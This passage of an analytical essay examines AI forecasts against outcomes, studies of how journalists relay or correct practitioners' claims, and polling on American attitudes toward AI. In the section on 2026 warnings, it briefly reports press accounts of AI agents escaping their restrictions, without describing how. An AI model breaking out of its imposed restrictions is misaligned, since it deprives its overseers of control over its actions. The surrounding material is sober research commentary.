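In 2025 the institute started a second project, a panel that repeatedly forecasts AI progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. AI did so 14 years before that deadline. The forecast's Brier score was good, at 0.16, but the score doesn't account for how early the event came.

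Forecasts with shorter deadlines give more evidence of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a forecasting round that opened on 20 April 2026. One question was about METR's 80% time horizon, which measures how long a human expert takes to do software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, already close to both forecasts.

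The superforecasters seem to have revised their views since 2022, when they were much more doubtful about AI than the experts. In 2026 their median date for AGI was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which each group gave an 80% chance. To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

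### Benchmarks against forecasts

Few people expected benchmark scores to rise as fast as they did in 2025 and 2026. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. On Tier 4, its hardest section, the best score rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

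Todd, who writes about AI progress and joined the institute's panel in August 2025, reviewed these forecasts, including some of Todd's own. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did the same for *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. They also cite a separate survey of forecasts for 2025. Both sets of forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software.

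| Measure and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
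| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (survey) | 81% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. Todd gives two reasons. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. Second, Todd had misread how benchmark scores grow. Going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled can be only a few steps from a very high one. This growth pattern may also partly explain the misses on SWE-bench, where the best score was already 72% when *AI 2027* came out, because gains in percentage points shrink again near the top of a test.

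Some dismissals did worse than the forecasts. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the leap in mathematics in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. This was also a bad miss, with a Brier score of 0.86, but unlike Marcus's phrase, it allowed that AI might succeed.

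Kokotajlo and Lifland found that progress on the numerical measures in their forecast, *AI 2027*, had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised that estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a development they had expected to take a year would take 16 months. They were assessing their own forecast, but they published the individual predictions and results so that others can check them.

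### Tasks that are hard to check

Benchmark forecasts concern tasks whose answers can be checked, and AI companies can train their systems on them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, where no simple test can show whether the work is good. In their first trials of open-ended research, AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. Kapoor and colleagues say that agents cannot *yet* do such research and plan to repeat the trials with newer models, so their claim is much safer than Kambhampati's "cannot".

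The Remote Labor Index is some evidence against their view. Freelance projects are messier than mathematics problems, and people have to judge the results, yet the best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. But each project comes with a client's brief and a professional's version to compare with, whereas an agent that does research has to find a worthwhile question first.

Three days after Kapoor and colleagues published their essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of progress. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel starts with mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium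 problem in 88 hours. Patel grants the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that the models did this without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. Mathematicians need such questions because they want to understand their subject, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method works, which they can measure. Patel therefore argues that AI research would suit current systems even better than mathematics does, and that once AI had automated it, progress everywhere else would speed up.

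The weakest part of the argument is the comparison between checking a proof and checking a training method. Software can verify a proof with little computing power, but a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out takes a great deal of computing power. Patel could answer that companies already spend this computing power and that AI would waste less of it. The rejected papers are only partial evidence against Patel's view, because a company can profit from a better training recipe that no reviewer would think worth publishing.

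Specialists still disagree widely. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If it happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) will be 0.64 for Erdil and below 0.25 for Kokotajlo, compared with 0.04 and above 0.25 if it doesn't.

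### Which way the errors run

AI company leaders' forecasts look either reckless or nearly right, depending on how one scores them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026. Only one, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal, had come true on time. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code. Todd, by contrast, thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

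These assessments are compatible. In the ledger, a forecast that comes true a few months late counts as a failure, while Todd considers how late it was. Five high-profile predictions are also a tiny sample, and such predictions tend to be extreme. But Todd's rule comes from 18 months of unusually fast progress, and it would not have made Musk's 2015 remark about self-driving accurate.

Company leaders have mostly erred by predicting advances too early, particularly in workplaces rather than on tests. Researchers and superforecasters have mostly erred by underestimating progress on benchmarks, especially in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue. SWE-bench is an exception, so it would be wrong to assume that AI will always exceed experts' forecasts.

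Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to judge. The pioneers' dates were much too early, but the long dates in recent surveys may be too late, since respondents gave much earlier dates after ChatGPT appeared. Flat statements that AI cannot do something have held up worst when software could check the results. Cautious forecasts about the wider economy have so far held up better. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

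## Do journalists pass claims on or correct them?

Most people learn of practitioners' claims through journalists, who select, shorten and retell them. Journalists can add a correction to a claim or drop its caveats, and both have happened. In 1954 the Jamestown Post-Journal printed parts of IBM's press release almost word for word, while in 2025 Nusca reported Bloom's rebuttal alongside Weil's claim about the Erdős problems. To find out which is more common, researchers need many stories and something to compare them with. Health news is the best source because its stories often start from a university press release, which is based on a published paper.

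### Exaggeration in health news

In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers they described and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper. For instance, if a paper reported only that wine drinkers had more cancer, a story saying that wine increases the risk of cancer was an exaggeration.

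| Type of exaggeration | Releases containing it | Stories containing it, if the release did | Stories containing it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these rates, about three quarters of the exaggerations in the stories had already appeared in the press releases, and journalists added the rest. Scientists share the blame with press officers, who usually draft releases with them and send them out only with their approval. Exaggeration didn't clearly increase coverage. Journalists covered 57% of the releases with inflated causal claims and 50% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

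The figures are correlations, as Sumner and colleagues stressed. Some findings may tempt a press officer and a journalist into the same overstatement even if the journalist never reads the release. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. For causal claims the result was almost identical, with 82% of stories exaggerating when the release did and 16% when it didn't. For advice the link disappeared. They suspected this was because of how they had defined exaggeration, which would have included a journalist who reported a benefit of chocolate and sensibly added that readers shouldn't eat too much of it. They also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so it isn't settled whether exaggeration helps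 a release get into the news.

An experiment can give stronger evidence of cause and effect. For *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) analysed 312 draft press releases that nine British press offices had agreed to send them before publication. They randomly assigned each draft one of four kinds of suggestion: wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect, both of these, or only a harmless synonym. The press offices were free to refuse the suggestions.

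The randomised comparison showed little difference. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested better-matched wording in press releases and 52% when they hadn't. For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62% and 60%. But the trial had hardly changed what journalists saw, since 82% of the main claims in releases about observational studies were suitably cautious without a suggestion and 91% with one. Press offices seem to have been growing more careful anyway. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer overstated causal claims in releases after the 2014 study appeared.

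Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by what they finally contained, which gives up the benefit of randomisation. When a release included an explicit statement about cause and effect, 20% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with fewer than 1% when it didn't. Cautious wording did not reduce coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested aligning the claims.

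Journalists who cover AI probably behave in much the same way, but they have less to check against. A health reporter can read the paper behind a claim, but an AI company may announce a product without publishing a paper, and a forecast has no results to examine. Even a careful reporter could not have traced GPT-4's bar exam percentile, because OpenAI gave no source for it.

### Who gets quoted about AI

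Research on the decade before ChatGPT mostly suggests that press coverage of AI was favorable, although practitioners often complain that the press is hostile to them. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists privately describe the coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots".

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018), a study for Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Brennen and Nielsen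 thought that journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve.

The Reuters Institute's announcement of this research, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, contained an error. It stated that a third of articles were based on industry sources, whereas Nielsen describes the figure as a third of the unique sources. The two measures can differ greatly because one executive may appear in a single article or in fifty. Anyone who relied on the announcement would have repeated the error.

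Product launches are reasonable to report, and a story that begins with one can still be sceptical. Nusca's sceptical story began with a company executive's post. The 60% figure therefore shows that companies largely decided what the British press wrote about, but not that the press believed them.

Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues (*Entraîner l'actualité*, 2023) used software to extract names and topics from 7,244 articles that five Canadian publications printed between 2012 and 2021. Around 45% of the French-language articles appeared in the business pages. The team also interviewed 14 journalists, one of whom estimated that the press presents new technologies in a very "wow" way 90% of the time.

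The same few experts kept appearing. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), an English summary of the findings, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who founded a large AI institute in Montreal, was named nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most mentioned critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and no academic who studies AI critically had more than 40. One journalist gave an understandable reason for such choices, asking who could be better to talk to about AI than "the one who is actually making it". Journalists also had little space for technical detail, so the experts talked mostly about what AI would do for society, a subject on which they had less special knowledge and more of a stake.

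These counts show whom the press regarded as an authority, but not what those people said. Bengio signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, so mentions of Bengio aren't always about AI's promise. Hawking is also an odd choice as the leading sceptic, because Hawking's best-known worry was that AI would become too powerful. Quoting Hawking therefore wouldn't necessarily correct exaggerated claims about what AI could do.

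In a later article, *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge ask why disputes about AI that are common in research and policy so rarely appear in the established press. Business coverage is probably part of the reason. Business reporters want to know who is investing and what they will sell, and a dispute over whether a test measures what its name suggests doesn't fit easily into such a story.

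### A disappointed year

By the early 2020s, some American newspapers covered AI much less favorably. Vicsek et al. analyzed the 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it stressed benefits or costs. Benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%. The researchers also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and they counted university researchers who had built the product as having one.

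| Whom the journalist quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Quoting an independent expert may make a story more critical, but journalists also choose their sources to suit the story. A reporter writing about a launch calls the company, and one investigating a biased hiring tool calls the people it rejected, so the subject may determine both the tone and the sources. The bottom row also includes articles that quoted no one, and columnists arguing a point often quote no one. Sourcing alone therefore doesn't explain the 59-point gap between the top and bottom rows.

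Even in articles that quoted only people with a stake, some journalists emphasised costs by adding their own doubts. They did this in 38% of such articles in the New York Times, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

Most articles contained neither hype nor its opposite. Grand claims usually took up only a sentence or two and were linked to someone in industry who was developing the product. Disappointment was more common and was sometimes an article's whole subject. The New York Times called Watson, IBM's once-famous question-answering system, "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris". The Wall Street Journal, the most favourable of the three to AI, ran an article in June 2022 headlined "Tech giants pour billions into AI, but hype doesn't always match reality".

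Some of this criticism came from practitioners. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's work on AI ethics, wrote in the Washington Post that scientists should stop claiming to be creating "über-intelligence" and that the media should stop falling for it. Here too the press was passing on practitioners' claims, in this case the claim that others had exaggerated.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the sample ended. The disappointed articles were right that Watson had fallen short of IBM's promises. But Vicsek et al. point out that describing AI's present failings without mentioning what might change can leave readers expecting more of the same. Some journalists described progress as a series of small steps, and a few welcomed its slowness because it would protect jobs. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and journalists who had learned to distrust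 earlier promises were about as unprepared for the next two years as anyone else.

### After ChatGPT

Coverage in the three American papers peaked in 2019, declined, and then rose sharply in 2023. So many articles appeared that most researchers have since studied only headlines or parts of articles, and Vicsek et al. found that their conclusions differ. Some report more emphasis on risks than before, while one preprint argues that positive coverage still dominates. Nielsen quotes a study that describes British headlines as swinging between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". A Columbia University study from May 2023 found utopian and dystopian extremes in the early coverage of ChatGPT, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

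João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they did not find that journalists had simply hyped AI. The papers reported conflicts between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and journalists at all three compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Coverage in all three also treated AI's impact as unavoidable and its course as uncertain, which the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability".

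Magalhães argues that this assumption served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. That is partly a political complaint. The journalists who expected AI to change society greatly look right, now that more than a billion people use it. But a reporter who treats those changes as certain can easily write as though nobody could have stopped or redirected them, which is a separate question. A practitioner's claim can get into a story this way without anyone quoting the practitioner.

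*Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) reviews several recent studies of the press. In China, journalists amplified the excitement about ChatGPT even though few people there could use it, and commercially driven outlets relied most on technology companies and their executives. In Germany, even detailed reports on how a particular organisation used AI supported a general story of inevitable transformation. *AI hype through an African lens* (2026) examines how African online news presents AI as an economic necessity. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) finds more variety in English- and Spanish-language news. Its six main narratives include surveillance and the politics of data as well as technology as business.

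The label "AI", which McCarthy chose seventy years ago, may affect whom journalists use as sources. According to a summary of *AI hype in journalism*, an editorial by Dodds and colleagues, reporters covering automation used to rely on government officials and administrators, but turned to technology executives once the same subject became "AI".

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted, so their different findings could all be right about the same article. Suppose a newspaper reports that a software company has launched an AI assistant for accountants. The journalist quotes the chief executive and a sceptical professor, avoids superlatives, and remarks that accountancy will never be the same. Brennen and Nielsen would have counted this as an article centred on industry. The Canadian team would have counted the people named. Vicsek et al. would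 have found mixed sources and no hype, and Magalhães and Smit would have noticed the assumption that change is inevitable.

Whether a study finds hype depends most on how it defines hype. Vicsek et al. require both extravagant language and rising attention, and by that definition 2021–22 was not a period of hype. But benefits outnumbered costs in the same 208 articles, so a researcher who equated hype with favourable coverage could have reached the opposite conclusion.

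The choice of newspapers matters nearly as much. Benefits dominated in 58% of the Wall Street Journal's articles, 38% of the New York Times's and 29% of the Washington Post's. The Journal published almost half of the articles in the sample. Weighting each paper equally would have cut the lead of benefits over costs from nine points to about two. A study of business newspapers could therefore disagree with a study of general ones even if both covered the same week.

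The studies' dates explain some of their remaining differences. The British study describes 2018, when coverage was still rising, and the American one describes a dip between two peaks. Over ten years, the Canadian team saw coverage go from simple introductions to AI up to 2016, to a peak with more controversies between 2017 and 2020, and then to a plateau during which journalists increasingly took AI for granted.

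Headlines need to be considered separately from articles because journalists usually don't write them. Adams and colleagues note that a sub-editor, who is one step further from the source, normally does. A study of headlines can therefore find panic or wonder in a newspaper whose articles are sober. Headlines are still worth measuring because many people read nothing else, but they are weak evidence of whether the reporter checked the claim.

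None of these studies measured accuracy. Coders who sort articles into benefits and costs would treat "GPT-4 passes the bar exam" and "GPT-4 beats 90% of lawyers" alike, though only the first was true. They would mark a story saying that AI cannot reason as critical, whether or not the evidence supported it. A newspaper could therefore become more balanced but less accurate. Sumner and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing every story with the paper it covered. Researchers could do the same for AI when a company announcement comes with a technical report, though the method wouldn't work for forecasts.

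Starting from published articles also leaves out the claims that editors rejected. An editor who doubts a claim may decide not to run the story, which is perhaps the most effective correction, but it leaves no article to code. Sumner and colleagues began with press releases in their study of health news, so they knew that about half had led to no coverage. Researchers who search a newspaper archive for "artificial intelligence" see only the claims that were published.

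### What hype does for newsrooms

Journalists have their own reasons to take part in hype, which Lewis and colleagues argue does five things for journalism. Reporters and managers can gain status by becoming known as experts on AI or by making a point of resisting it. Editors use the hype to decide where to spend scarce money. News organisations adopt AI partly to look modern to readers and investors. Hype also pushes them into partnerships with AI companies or joint efforts to protect themselves, and it makes journalists reconsider what their job is.

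Staff at the Associated Press, the American news agency, found it easier to win support and resources for a project once they had presented it as an "AI project". The Associated Press also reports on AI, and a newsroom that has invested in AI tools has some interest in those tools turning out well. Some Chinese journalists worried enough about their independence to seek approval for reporting critically on companies that might become their employer's AI partners. A Canadian team found that newsrooms relied more and more on AI while their journalists hardly discussed what it meant for journalism.

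Lewis and colleagues propose a research framework and do not test how much any of this changes what newspapers print. Simpler pressures may matter more. Brennen blames cuts to specialist reporting, including science and technology, for some of the weaknesses in the British coverage. A general reporter with an afternoon to write about a new model has the company's announcement, a spokesperson, and perhaps a professor who hasn't had time to try the product. That reporter would probably repeat the company's figures even if the newsroom had never bought any AI software.

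## Do practitioners' claims change what the public believes?

AI companies have promoted their technology heavily for years, and most press coverage before ChatGPT was fairly favorable. Americans are still among the wariest people in the world about AI, so readers have not simply absorbed the companies' message.

### What Americans think of AI

The wording of a question can influence the answer, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys that asked about AI in different ways. In all five, more Americans were negative than positive. Roser included only pollsters who recruit people at random, because polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% did.

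The table below gives results from two Pew Research Center surveys (2026), one of which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Americans and AI 2026*, and from surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center and the Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The remaining respondents were unsure or didn't answer.

| Survey (2026) | What people chose between | Favourable | In between | Unfavourable |
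|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Excited or concerned about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Good or bad for society over 20 years | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Positive or negative | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More good or more harm in day-to-day life | 34% | Not offered | 53% |

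About a third of people choose a middle answer when one is offered, so the 9% or the 34%, quoted alone, partly reflects which answers the questionnaire allowed. The unfavourable answer leads every time, but its lead ranges from 19 to 43 points.

Most Americans also want AI to slow down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

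Roser points out that in 2021 about two Americans were mainly concerned about AI for every one who was mainly excited, and that the ratio is now more than five to one. Pew changed its introduction to the question in between, so the comparison is a little rough. Nearly all of the change had happened by August 2024, when 51% were mainly concerned and 11% mainly excited. The figures were 50% and 10% in June 2025, and 52% and 9% a year later. Over roughly the same period, the share of adults who used chatbots rose from 33% to 49% and AI companies made some of their boldest claims, but neither moved the national figures by more than a couple of points.

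### The gap between experts and everyone else

Between August and October 2024, Pew asked 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 other adults many of the same questions (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*).

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
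| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

The public and experts shared concerns besides inaccurate information. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions, and most people worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The public was sometimes less alarmed than the experts. For example, 33% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts.

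The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so they had all chosen to work on AI, and the figures describe only those who answered. The mix of experts also affects the result. Among those surveyed, 63% of men thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 36% of women, so a sample with more women would have been closer to the public's view. Academics were much less likely than company employees to trust companies to develop AI responsibly. The data are two years old, and Pew's 2026 surveys covered only the public, so the gap may have changed.

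This gap doesn't measure public ignorance. An expert knows more than a nurse about how language models work, but that doesn't settle whether the nurse will benefit from them. Experts with well-paid jobs in a booming field have good reason to expect a personal benefit.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) surveyed 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public about AI ten years ahead. They rated how likely each development was separately from whether it would be good. Experts rated a number of the developments as more likely than the public did. So the public may be less enthusiastic about AI partly because it expects less of it, and not only because it fears it more.

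### Do people overestimate what AI can already do?

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, most AI researchers said that public perceptions of AI don't match reality. People could be overestimating AI or underestimating it. The polls above don't show which, because their questions are about hopes, fears and the distant future, and a person can be right about what today's chatbots do and still fear future ones.

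*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI for small tasks with how often they did. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. Actual use was significantly higher than predicted on eight of the 12 easy tasks and three of the 12 difficult ones. The researchers conclude that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, much as METR's programmers overestimated how much time it saved them.

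Some people may also underestimate AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Many people could easily overestimate AI in some ways and underestimate it in others, relying on a chatbot for things they could do faster themselves while not knowing that OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium problem in September 2026.

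A proper test would name tasks, ask people whether AI can do them, and check their answers against AI's results. It would also have to name a system, because a free chatbot may fail at something that the best system does easily. A respondent who says "AI can't do that" may be right about the only AI they have tried, and about half of American adults don't use chatbots.

### Experiments on wording and warnings

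Critics from McDermott to LaCroix and colleagues have worried that words such as "learn" and "reason" mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change readers' views. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

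Hou and colleagues had four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products, written either with or without human-like language. In the human-like version of one passage, they wrote that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the plain version they referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

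The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will match doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the wordings on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the remaining one. They cite two earlier experiments that also found that such language had no overall effect on how people judged AI products.

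This is decent evidence that human-like wording in a single article has little effect. It is weaker evidence about years of exposure, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants had all been reading that chatbots "think" since at least 2022, and eight pages of careful wording would do little to undo that. Hou and colleagues also didn't ask participants what AI can do now, which is the belief that critics of human-like wording care about most.

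A fifth group, of 97 people, read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society less favourably (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). The first result is more reliable because people answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing differed between the two questionnaires, so part of that change could come from the questions themselves.

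Readers came away gloomier, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed their views about losing control of AI, the most specific belief on offer. Hou and colleagues had no group that read equally one-sided articles in AI's favour, so it's unclear whether promotion sways readers as much as alarm does. They also tested everyone in one sitting, so we don't know how long the gloom lasted.

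People hearing arguments in person seem to respond in a similar way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Self-described experts only lowered theirs, though there were very few of them. The audience was unusual, since 96% of those who answered both surveys agreed afterwards that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. The study therefore shows that arguments can change the views of interested newcomers, but it is weak evidence about people who would not have attended.

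### Did the warnings of 2026 change minds?

In the summer of 2026 the press reported that AI agents had escaped their restrictions, and people inside the industry warned that AI could kill everyone. Several journalists linked these warnings to the polls that followed. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, "in the wake of warnings from industry figures".

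One series of surveys fits that story. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, has asked 300 Americans at a time to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who listed AI, or something like it, was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. The question doesn't mention AI, so it can't prompt people to name it. But the participants were volunteers from Prolific, the kind of sample Roser avoided, and the Observatory puts little weight on the 34%. It attributes the rise to a mixture of faster progress and the summer's news, though this is a guess.

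Other measures hardly moved. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September, after the warnings, 53% did. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September 64% told AP-NORC much the same, although Pew had also offered a "not sure" option.

The warnings may therefore have taught more people that AI could be an extinction risk without making the public more hostile overall. Even that is uncertain, because the incidents and the warnings came at the same time, and people who read about an agent breaking out of its restrictions could see why it was worrying without an executive explaining it.

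### Other sources of belief

People also form opinions by using AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, people who used AI more also tended to trust it more and feel better about it. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell said the researchers could not tell whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more. Annenberg's early 2026 survey suggests that use does not fully explain Americans' opinions of AI.

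| Use of AI | Positive | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 11% | 46% | 23% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 23% | 34% | 5% |

Light users were almost as negative on balance as people who never used AI, and even heavy users were more often negative than positive. Unfamiliarity explains young adults' views even less well. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. According to Gallup, 47% of people aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

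Distrust of AI companies is widespread, but it may not explain the public's demand for rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. Gallup also reports falling trust in how businesses use AI. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that trust in technology firms made no significant difference to support for regulation. Support was stronger among people who saw more risk in AI and among people who knew more about it.

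Party loyalty matters too. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. President Trump has opposed a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), and some voters may be following him or reacting against him. Executives' claims reach both parties, so they can't easily explain the 22-point gap.

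Fiction is a poor explanation for the increase since December 2022, when 7% of the Observatory's respondents listed AI, because films about murderous robots were just as familiar then. Fiction may well still shape what people imagine when a pollster mentions AI, and the Observatory counted "robots" as an answer.

The best reason to doubt that companies' claims determine opinion is that opinion differs between countries, even though much the same companies make much the same claims everywhere. In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. GZERO Media (2026) describes a 15-country poll in which the United States and Canada were the most negative, while Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. GZERO links the pessimism of rich countries to fears for office and entry-level jobs,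 and the optimism of poorer ones to hopes of economic growth. Among the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell suggested that people who are already worried or stressed may carry that mood over to AI.

### Why promotion hasn't produced enthusiasm

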